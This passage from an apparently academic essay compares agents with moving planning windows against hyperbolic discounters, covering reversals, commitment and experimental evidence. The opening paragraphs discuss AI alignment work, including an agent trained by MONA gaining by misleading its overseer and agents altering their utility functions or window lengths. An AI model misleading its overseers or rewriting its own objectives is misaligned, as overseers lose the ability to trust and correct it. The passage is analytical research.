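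In a footnote, Tětek and colleagues state that the results of Everitt and colleagues hold for any time horizon or discounting, because one can rescale the utilities. This is right for a fixed end date, since the rescaled utilities can include any fixed set of calendar weights. But no single rescaling reproduces weights that move with the planner. Tětek and colleagues' own model assumes exponential discounting to keep preferences consistent.

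A planner whose window covers only the current date has no wish to bind its successors. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which an AI system optimises one step at a time, and an overseer's approval of that step replaces foresight. Its Theorem 3.1 shows that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. A planner with a window of H dates falls between these two agents, because it has an interest in its next H−1 successors but not in any after that.

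Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This describes the window planner's reversals well. When the planner turns to the 15 units at date 5, it is correctly pursuing its objective at that date and has no obligation to pursue the one it had at date 3. The objection has less force against the prices calculated above, because at date 3 the planner still has the old objective, can buy the lock, and scores higher if it does. A planner that maximises its score over two or more dates will take such an action whether or not rationality in general requires it.

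Other agents may also give the planner reasons to change. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an agent might alter its utility function to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail, if others can at least partly observe the function. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by assuming that what the agent observes does not depend on its modifications. Without that assumption, a lender might, for example, lend only to a planner whose window was long enough to count the penalties for default. The loan would arrive within the planner's current window, so the planner might lengthen its window to get it.

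Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, asks whether an AI system would want a more capable successor if it could not be sure that the successor shared its aims. He distinguishes three abilities: improving oneself, recognising the risk from a misaligned AI, and aligning an improved version. He thinks that the order in which these emerge decides whether a system seeks to improve itself, and that the safer orders are much more likely. A naive window planner that could lengthen its window would be able to improve itself but not to recognise the risk. A foreseeing planner would be able to do both, and it could easily align its successor, because the successor it wants differs from itself only in having a fixed end date. Real systems are unlikely to have objectives that are so simple to copy.

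### When the window is a limit on computation

So far, the planner has cared only about what happens within its window. If it instead cares about the infinite sum but can only search H dates ahead, lengthening the window enough serves its aims, because this removes most or all of the losses calculated earlier.

The planner has to discover this with the search it already has. If it scores a longer window as it would any other action, the search counts only the gains that fall inside the present window and produces the same figures as before. In the bill example, it counts the 10 that the improved planner would pay but not the endless fees that this would save, so it values the improvement at −5.5 and rejects it. In the stock example, it would value a window of 20 dates at −46 units. A planner that cares only about outcomes inside its window would make the same choice, but for a planner that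 is limited only in its search, the choice is an error.

The planner could avoid the error by reasoning about windows in general instead of searching. The upper bound on the loss, R·γ^H/(1−γ), always falls as the window grows, but the actual loss may not, as the entry example showed. A terminal value that counted the unpaid debt would also make the gain visible, but it would remove most of the need for a longer window.

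Small extensions may be useless. Lengthening the window from 5 dates to 13 changes nothing for the planner with the bill. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies a related case in which a human cares about a longer horizon than an agent chooses to use or can compute. In its model, agents with short horizons tend to seek risk and become neutral or averse to it as the horizon grows. The paper estimates how many steps the human would have to add before a safer action became the agent's best choice. A planner that tried longer windows one date at a time, and stopped when an extra date brought no improvement, could easily stop short of that number.

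### Households that choose how far ahead to plan

Cottle Hunt and colleagues model households that search for a window in almost this way. The households start work at 25, retire at 65 and die at 80. Every year, each household chooses a horizon from one year to the rest of its life. As in Caliendo and Aadland's model, neither consumption nor income beyond the horizon counts. The household starts with a horizon of one year and adds years until another would lower its score. It is naive and may choose a new horizon the next year.

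Planning takes effort, which the model represents as a loss of utility. A household with a horizon of h years receives utility of ln c − A·h for each year of the plan, with A set at 0.0754. Because a longer horizon increases both the yearly loss and the number of years it applies to, the total loss rises more than proportionally with the horizon.

Young households plan for about 25 years on average. College graduates, whose pay rises most steeply, plan for 29 years, high school graduates for 24, and people who didn't finish high school for 22. A horizon of this length includes the years of highest pay and leaves out the decline that follows. From their mid-30s to their mid-40s, households plan only up to the date of retirement. Because that date is fixed, their horizon shortens by one year every year, and Cottle Hunt and colleagues note that households are time-consistent during such periods.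 Households leave retirement out until it is about 20 years away because including it would mean spreading the same income over more years, not because they want to commit themselves to a plan.

The short planners reach retirement with much less wealth than households in the standard model, which plan for their whole remaining lives. The abstract puts their wealth at "just over half" of the standard figure, but the body of the paper reports that households in the standard model hold 45 per cent more, which would put the short planners at 69 per cent. Cottle Hunt and colleagues chose the cost of planning so that average consumption would peak at age 45, as it does in American data, so the 25-year horizon is not a measurement of how people plan.

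They then add a state pension financed by a 10.6 per cent payroll tax. Young households now plan less far ahead, because the tax leaves them less future pay to plan for. Middle-aged households plan further ahead, because retirement now brings some income. Welfare falls for every group, by the equivalent of 7 to 8 per cent of consumption. But if the least educated households keep their old rule for choosing a horizon, the pension makes them about 1 per cent better off. For them, the extra effort of planning further ahead outweighs the benefit of steadier consumption. A longer window can therefore leave a household worse off even when it improves the household's saving.

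### Comparing sums of different lengths

The households choose their horizon by comparing a sum over 25 years with a sum over 26. The extra year changes the planned amounts, but it also adds a term whose sign depends on the units. Measuring consumption in cents instead of dollars raises ln c by 4.6 in every year. This doesn't affect the choice between plans of equal length, because each gains the same total. But a longer plan gains more than a shorter one, so the change of units alone can make the household plan further ahead.

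The stock example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose planning takes no time or effort and the planner picks the window whose best plan has the highest score. With a stock of 100 units, the planner picks a window of 21 dates. If we call the same stock 1 unit, the logarithms become negative and the planner picks a window of one date. If we call it 100,000 units, the planner picks a window of 147 dates.

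Cottle Hunt and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a footnote. Even when planning costs nothing, a household prefers a longer horizon only if it yields a larger sum. In their simulations it always does, because lifetime resources are large enough. But under logarithmic utility, "large enough" has a meaning only once the unit is fixed. Adjusting their cost of planning cannot fully offset a change of unit, because the cost per year depends on the length of the horizon and the effect of the change does not. The lengths of the horizons therefore depend on the unit, although the basic trade-off they describe, between counting more income and spreading it over more years, does not.

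The households also judge each horizon by the score that horizon produces, like the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, which prefers whichever utility function will give it the highest score. A household that leaves retirement out of its horizon avoids a low score without making its retirement any better.

One possible correction is to rescale the sums. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* divides a discounted sum over n steps by 1 − γ^n to make it comparable with an infinite sum. The planner then compares weighted averages, so a change of unit adds the same amount to every horizon. This works well for a steady stream of rewards but poorly for the planner with the stock. That planner's average is highest when it consumes everything at once, so it would always choose a window of one date.

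A fair comparison must score every window over the same dates, using the path the planner would actually follow. For the households, those dates are the rest of their lives. By that standard, no horizon can beat planning for the whole of life if planning takes no effort. When planning does take effort, a household would have to work out how its whole life would go under each horizon before it could tell which one was worth it.

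## How the reversals differ from those of hyperbolic discounting

The best-known preference reversals come from hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay. A hyperbolic discounter switches from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one when the smaller one is near. The window planner switches in the opposite direction, when the larger reward enters its window.

### The two formulas

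Psychologists usually write the present value of an amount A at delay D as

A/(1 + κD),

where a higher κ means steeper discounting. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, trace this form to the psychologist Mazur. With κ = 1 the weights at delays of 0 to 4 steps are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The first step of delay removes half of the value, the next a third of what remains, and the next a quarter.

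Economists mostly use the quasi-hyperbolic form, which Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson popularised in 1997. Its weights are

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on,

with β and δ both below 1. In *The Hyperbolic Consumption Model*, Angeletos, Laibson and colleagues (2001) set β at 0.7 and δ at 0.957 for steps of a year. Putting off an immediate reward by a year then costs 33 per cent of its value, and each further year costs 4.3 per cent.

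### Two rewards again

The table applies the hyperbolic formula with κ = 1 to the choice between 10 units at date 6 and 15 units at date 9. The last column gives the preference of the planner with H = 5 and γ = 0.95.

| Date | Score of 10 units | Score of 15 units | Hyperbolic discounter prefers | Window planner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 15 units | neither |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | neither | neither |
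| 2 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 10 units | 10 units |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 10 units | 10 units |
| 4 | 3.33 | 2.50 | 10 units | 10 units |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 10 units | 15 units |
| 6 | 10.00 | 3.75 | 10 units | 15 units |

Between date 0 and date 6, the hyperbolic weight on the sooner reward grows sevenfold, from 1/7 to 1, while the weight on the later one grows only from 1/10 to 1/4. The discounted value of the sooner reward therefore rises relative to that of the later one at every step, and the two are equal at date 1.

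With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, a quasi-hyperbolic discounter switches later. While both rewards are in the future, β multiplies both and doesn't change their ranking, so the discounter prefers the 15 units. At date 6 the 10 units are immediate, so β doesn't reduce their value, and the discounter takes them because the 15 units are worth only 15·0.7·0.857 = 9.0.

Early commitment helps the hyperbolic discounter but harms the window planner. Suppose again that the rewards lie at the ends of two roads. If the roads split at date 3, the hyperbolic discounter gets the 15 units and the window planner gets the 10. If they split at date 6, the discounter gets the 10 and the planner gets the 15.

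Both reversals change direction when the outcomes are costs instead of rewards. If the choice is between paying 10 at date 6 and paying 15 at date 9, the hyperbolic discounter intends at date 0 to pay early, but from date 2 prefers to pay late. The window planner first intends to pay late and then decides to pay early.

### What sets the date of the switch

With the hyperbolic formula, a discounter prefers a later reward b to a sooner reward a, with a gap of g steps between them, as long as the sooner one is more than

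a·g/(b − a) − 1/κ

steps away. In the example this is 6 − 1/κ, or 5 steps when κ is 1. The date of the switch therefore depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their dates. The window planner switches when the later reward enters the window, whatever its size, provided it is large enough to win once both are in view.

An experimenter could use this difference to tell the two apart. If the later reward is 20 units instead of 15, the hyperbolic discounter's tie moves from date 1 to date 4, but the window planner still switches at date 5. If the later reward stays at 15 units but arrives at date 10 instead of date 9, the window planner switches one date later, at date 6, while the hyperbolic discounter's tie moves two dates earlier, to date −1.

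Reducing short-sightedness also affects the two reversals differently, making the window planner's earlier and the hyperbolic discounter's later. For a planner that starts at date 0, windows of five, six, seven, eight and nine dates produce a switch at dates 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and a window of ten produces none. Lowering κ from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 moves the hyperbolic discounter's tie from date 1 to dates 2, 3 and 4. At 1/6 or below, the discounter never comes to prefer the 10 units. Extreme short-sightedness removes only the window planner's reversal. A window of three dates is short enough to do so, but however high κ is, the hyperbolic discounter still prefers the 15 units when the 10 are six or more steps away.

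### Using up the stock

The plain hyperbolic formula gives no usable answer in the stock example, because the weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity and any positive share consumed now is too much. The quasi-hyperbolic form does. With β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 and no end date, all the later weights add up to

0.7·0.95/0.05 = 13.3,

and with logarithmic utility the discounter consumes 1/(1 + 13.3), or 7.0 per cent, of its stock at each date. From date 2 onwards it plans to consume 5 per cent, because β does not affect the comparison between two later dates. When date 2 comes, it is the present, and the discounter again takes 7.0 per cent.

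| | Window planner, H = 5 | Quasi-hyperbolic discounter |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption at date 1 | 22.1 | 7.0 |
| Planned at date 1 for date 2 | 21.0 | 4.7 |
| Actual consumption at date 2 | 17.2 | 6.5 |
| Change from plan | −18% | +40% |
| Stock after date 5, planned at date 1 | 0 | 75.8 |
| Stock after date 5, actual | 28.7 | 69.6 |

The window planner and the quasi-hyperbolic discounter both start by consuming more than the 5 per cent that an exponential discounter without a window would choose. After that, the window planner keeps saving more than it intended, while the quasi-hyperbolic discounter keeps saving less than it intended.

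### What each would bind itself to

A foreseeing planner of either kind wants its successors to use its current weights. A window planner therefore wants its deadline to stay fixed. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter gives later dates the weights βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, each δ times the one before, so successors that discount exponentially at δ, with no end date, would carry out its plan exactly. Angeletos and colleagues note that with perfect commitment, a foreseeing quasi-hyperbolic consumer would behave much like an exponential one.

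This does not hold for the plain hyperbolic formula. Seen from date 1, a reward n steps after date k has the weight 1/(1 + κ(k−1+n)), and

1 + κ(k−1+n) = (1 + κ(k−1))·(1 + κ′n), where κ′ = κ/(1 + κ(k−1)).

The ideal successor at date k is therefore another hyperbolic discounter with a lower κ′. If κ is 1 at date 1, it should be 1/2 at date 2, 1/3 at date 3 and so on. This keeps the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 fixed to the calendar dates 1, 2, 3. Each successor is more patient than the last, whereas a window planner would choose successors that look less and less far ahead.

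In the stock example, the quasi-hyperbolic discounter would pay much less than the window planner for a commitment. Its actual consumption exceeds the plan made at date 1 from date 2 to date 17 and falls short of it from date 18 onwards. By the weights of date 1, following the plan scores 0.90 more than the realised path. Since the weights add up to 14.3, that is worth a share of the stock equal to

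1 − e^(−0.90/14.3) = 0.06,

or 6 units, compared with 31 for the window planner.

Commitment improves long-run outcomes for the quasi-hyperbolic discounter but not for the window planner. Measured by an infinite discounted sum with δ = 0.95 and no β, the path without commitment is as bad as losing 6.5 of the 100 units. A commitment that binds from date 2 onwards reduces this loss to 0.3 units, not counting whatever the discounter gives up to commit.

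Hyperbolic households and window planners that foresee their later choices would save differently. In the model of Angeletos and colleagues, hyperbolic households with this foresight put wealth into an asset like housing, which costs $10,000 plus 10 per cent of its value to sell, partly because the cost deters them from spending the wealth later. A window planner with the same foresight would avoid such an asset because it wants its successors to spend more.

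Animals also seem to have some demand for commitment. The psychiatrist George Ainslie reports that pigeons and rats can learn to use devices whose only effect is to prevent their own later reversals. This demand alone does not indicate hyperbolic discounting, because a window planner that foresees its reversals has it too. The reward the animal locks in distinguishes the two. Ainslie describes these devices as a defence against impulses towards smaller, sooner rewards, which fits a hyperbolic curve but not a window.

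| | Window planner | Hyperbolic discounter |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | the later reward enters the window | the sooner reward becomes imminent |
| Direction | from sooner to later | from later to sooner |
| Change in relative value | a single jump at a sharp date | gradual; in the quasi-hyperbolic form, a jump when the sooner reward falls due |
| Effect of a longer window or lower κ | an earlier switch, then none | a later switch, then none |
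| Preferred commitment | a fixed deadline | its present weights, with no end date |

### Two reasons to keep waiting

Both kinds of planner can postpone something forever. A naive quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and no window does so in the entry example, where the cycle pays −1, +3, −1, +3 and so on. Entering now scores −1 + 0.5·9.95 = 3.97, and waiting one step scores 0.5·8.05 = 4.03. The discounter waits and then faces the same choice at the next step, so it never enters. It gives up a cycle worth 8.95 for an apparent gain of about 0.05 at each step. With β above 0.53 it would enter.

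The quasi-hyperbolic discounter waits because the immediate loss of 1 counts in full, while a postponed loss counts for less than half. The window planner with H = 3 waits because delay moves a different loss beyond the end of its window. Suppose the cycle starts with 0 instead of −1 whenever the planner enters. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter now enters at once, because entering scores 4.97 and waiting scores 4.48. The window planner still waits, because waiting scores 2.43 and entering scores 1.89.

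A hyperbolic discounter also collects the reward that Lattimore and Hutter's agent never collects, which grows from 1/2 towards 1. With κ = 1, the 1/2 available at date 1 is worth more than any later amount after discounting, so the discounter takes it immediately.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes an early simulation that produced endless postponement. The agents had a perfect model of a small world, so new information could not change their plans. At every step, an agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which took six consecutive steps. It planned by sampling 10,000 possible futures to a depth of ten steps. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the previous step's plan.

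Of the hyperbolic agents tested, with κ from 1.0 to 3.0, only the one with κ = 1.8 acted inconsistently, and it did so at all 200 steps. At each step it planned to take the reward of 4 once more and set out for the reward of 1,000 at the next step.

The mechanism is clear, but the value of κ is doubtful. Under the published formula and rewards, an agent with κ = 1.8 should set out at once, because setting out scores about 100 and waiting one step scores about 89. Lamont and colleagues also report that agents with a low κ settled for the reward of 4 and those with a high κ went for the reward of 1,000, although a higher κ means steeper discounting. The parameter in the program may not have been the same as κ in the formula.

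Their exponential agents, with discount factors from 0.1 to 1.0, never acted inconsistently. These agents were receding-horizon planners with a search depth of ten steps. For discount factors of 0.6 or more, their plans did vary near the end, depending on how much of the next journey to the 1,000 fitted inside the search. But the test compared only the next action, because plans are unreliable close to the cutoff, so it excluded the changes that a window most often causes. The window was also long enough to keep the first action right.

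A third type of agent gave calendar date t the weight t^(−1.01). These are almost exactly the weights that a hyperbolic discounter with κ = 1 would commit itself to. The agent took the reward of 4 for about 100 steps, then began to alternate between the two rewards, and eventually went only for the reward of 1,000, without ever acting inconsistently.

### Trading with a planner before and after it switches

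Suppose a trader charges a fee to swap a claim on one reward for a claim on the other. A naive window planner that holds the claim on 15 units would pay up to 8.6 at date 3 to swap it for the claim on 10, and up to 2.7 at date 5 to swap back. After both swaps, it holds its original claim and has paid two fees. A naive hyperbolic discounter with κ = 1 that holds the claim on 10 units can lose money in the same way. It would pay at most 0.07 at date 0 to swap it for the claim on 15, but up to 6.25 at date 6 to swap back.

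A foreseeing planner would refuse the first exchange, because it knows it would reverse it.

Competition between traders also protects a naive planner. If the market discounts by 5 per cent per step, the planner can exchange a claim on 15 units at date 9 for 12.9 units at date 6, and later trade the 12.9 back for the 15, losing nothing. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that competitive markets protect consumers whom a monopolist could have exploited. Their result holds for any beliefs consumers have about their own later behaviour and for any time-separable preferences, meaning that the score adds up a separate term for each date, as a window planner's does.

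Trading costs weaken the protection. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version with the same title, find that with these costs a Dutch book (a series of trades that leaves someone strictly worse off) is plausible only for people who mispredict their own behaviour. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* shows that a consumer with changing tastes is in general open to such trades, unless some unchanging utility function would lead to the same choices. Both kinds of planner meet this condition in the stock example, but they can still use up the stock too quickly at fair prices.

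### Can behaviour tell them apart?

Records of consumption alone may not be enough to distinguish a quasi-hyperbolic discounter from a window planner. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with δ = 0.95 and β = 0.185 consumes 22.1 per cent of its stock at each date, exactly like the planner with the five-date window. They differ only in their plans. At date 1, the quasi-hyperbolic discounter plans to consume 3.9 units at date 2, while the window planner plans to consume 21.0.

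*Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) shows that a test of consumption data published by Blow and colleagues in 2021 is too permissive. The test checks only the first-order conditions for a best choice, so it can attribute to a quasi-hyperbolic consumer data that no such consumer would produce in equilibrium.

Researchers can ask people for their plans directly, but in most experiments they ask only once. Keren and Roelofsma, for example, had respondents choose between a smaller amount and a larger one four weeks later. They found that 82 per cent preferred the smaller amount when it was immediate, but only 37 per cent did when it was 26 weeks away. Read and colleagues point out that such answers don't establish a reversal. A teenager who wants to buy a present for a birthday in three weeks may prefer $100 now to $110 in four weeks, and $110 in thirty weeks to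 $100 in twenty-six, without ever changing a plan. To observe a reversal, researchers have to offer the same person the same two dated rewards twice.

Read and colleagues did this in two experiments. In the first, 128 people chose on four successive Tuesdays between amounts such as £20 within a day and £21 a week later, and each week one participant in fifteen received an amount they had chosen. In the second, 201 people chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 one in five weeks. Three weeks later they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again, and the $20 certificate was now available within the hour.

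The table compares their results with those of three earlier studies that they describe. Ainslie and Haendel offered patients in a substance abuse programme a sum of money on Friday or 25 per cent more on Monday. Read and van Leeuwen let people choose between fruit and junk food, first a week ahead and again just before eating. Sayman and Öncüler had business students choose between sums of money.

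| Study | Switches to the sooner or more tempting option | Switches to the later or healthier option |
|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel, 1983 | 26 | 4 |
| Read and van Leeuwen, 1998 | 70 | 5 |
| Sayman and Öncüler, 2009 | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | 19 | 20 |

Hyperbolic discounting predicts that the first column should dominate, but it does not in the money experiments of Read and colleagues. Yet in the first week of the first experiment, 47 per cent chose the smaller sum when it was immediate and 38 or 39 per cent when it was delayed. Participants showed this familiar pattern when asked once, but did not later switch in the direction it suggests.

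A moving window can explain switches to the later reward but not to the earlier one. To explain those in the second experiment, the window would have to include the $20 at three weeks but leave out the $21 at five. Such a window is far shorter than the horizons of a year or more that most people report in surveys about family finances. A few participants did reason this way. One thought five weeks was a long time to wait for an extra dollar but two weeks was reasonable, and four of those who switched to the later certificate gave explanations of this sort. Since switches in the two directions were almost equally common, changing circumstances and indecision are more likely causes of most of them. For example, one participant switched to the $20 after remembering her husband's birthday.

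The lopsided results may also have other causes. Read and colleagues suspect that the patients and the business students influenced one another, in opposite directions. Junk food is also more tempting when it is in front of you, whatever the delay. So the 66 switches among the students are weak evidence for a window, even though they go in the direction a window would predict.

*Choice Reversal without Temptation* (Casari and Dragone, 2015) describes a task in which no discount function that falls with delay predicts a reversal. Participants had to listen to twenty minutes of annoying noise in one of three sessions, two weeks apart. Anyone who discounts should prefer the last session and still prefer it when asked again. Of the 161 people who completed the experiment, only 11 ranked the sessions from latest to earliest, while 98 ranked them in the opposite order, with the same-day session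 first.

Ninety people had not yet heard the noise by the second session and chose again between hearing it that day and two weeks later. Twenty reversed their earlier ranking of those dates. By the published counts, 13 postponed the noise and 7 brought it forward. A planner with a window of less than two weeks would at first be indifferent between the two later sessions, so it might rank them either way and then postpone. But such a planner would also rank the first day last, and only 4 of the 20 fit that description.

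Casari and Dragone think uncertainty is the likely cause. People may not know in advance how unpleasant the noise will be on a given day. Of the 114 participants who could bid money for the right to revise their ranking, 44 did. Neither hyperbolic discounting nor a window gives them a reason to bid in this task.

The way people are questioned can also make them appear to have a particular discount function. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2012), in *Interpreting Time Horizon Effects in Inter-Temporal Choice*, used two representative German samples, of 500 and 1,503 people, and real payments. In the smaller sample, they measured the annual return each person required to wait from now to month 6, from now to month 12, and from month 6 to month 12. The average was about 37 per cent for each six-month wait and about 31 per cent for the full year.

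Different pairs of these figures support different theories. Comparing the first six months with the full year suggests that impatience falls with delay, as in hyperbolic discounting. Comparing the two six-month periods suggests exponential discounting. Comparing the full year with its second half suggests that impatience rises with delay. Of the 344 people whom Dohmen and colleagues could classify, about 11 per cent consistently fitted each of the three types, and the other two thirds fitted none. The participants made all these choices in one interview, so the study did not directly observe any reversals.

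A planner with a window longer than a year would require the same return in all three comparisons. A planner with a window of between six and twelve months would require an ordinary return for the first six months but refuse to wait until month 12, however much was offered. Neither pattern matches the averages. Some planners of the second kind could still have been in the sample, but they would have been among the 156 of 500 people whom Dohmen and colleagues left out of the count. Those people could not be classified because they refused even the highest return offered, about 50 per cent a year, in two or more comparisons, as would anyone who was simply very impatient.
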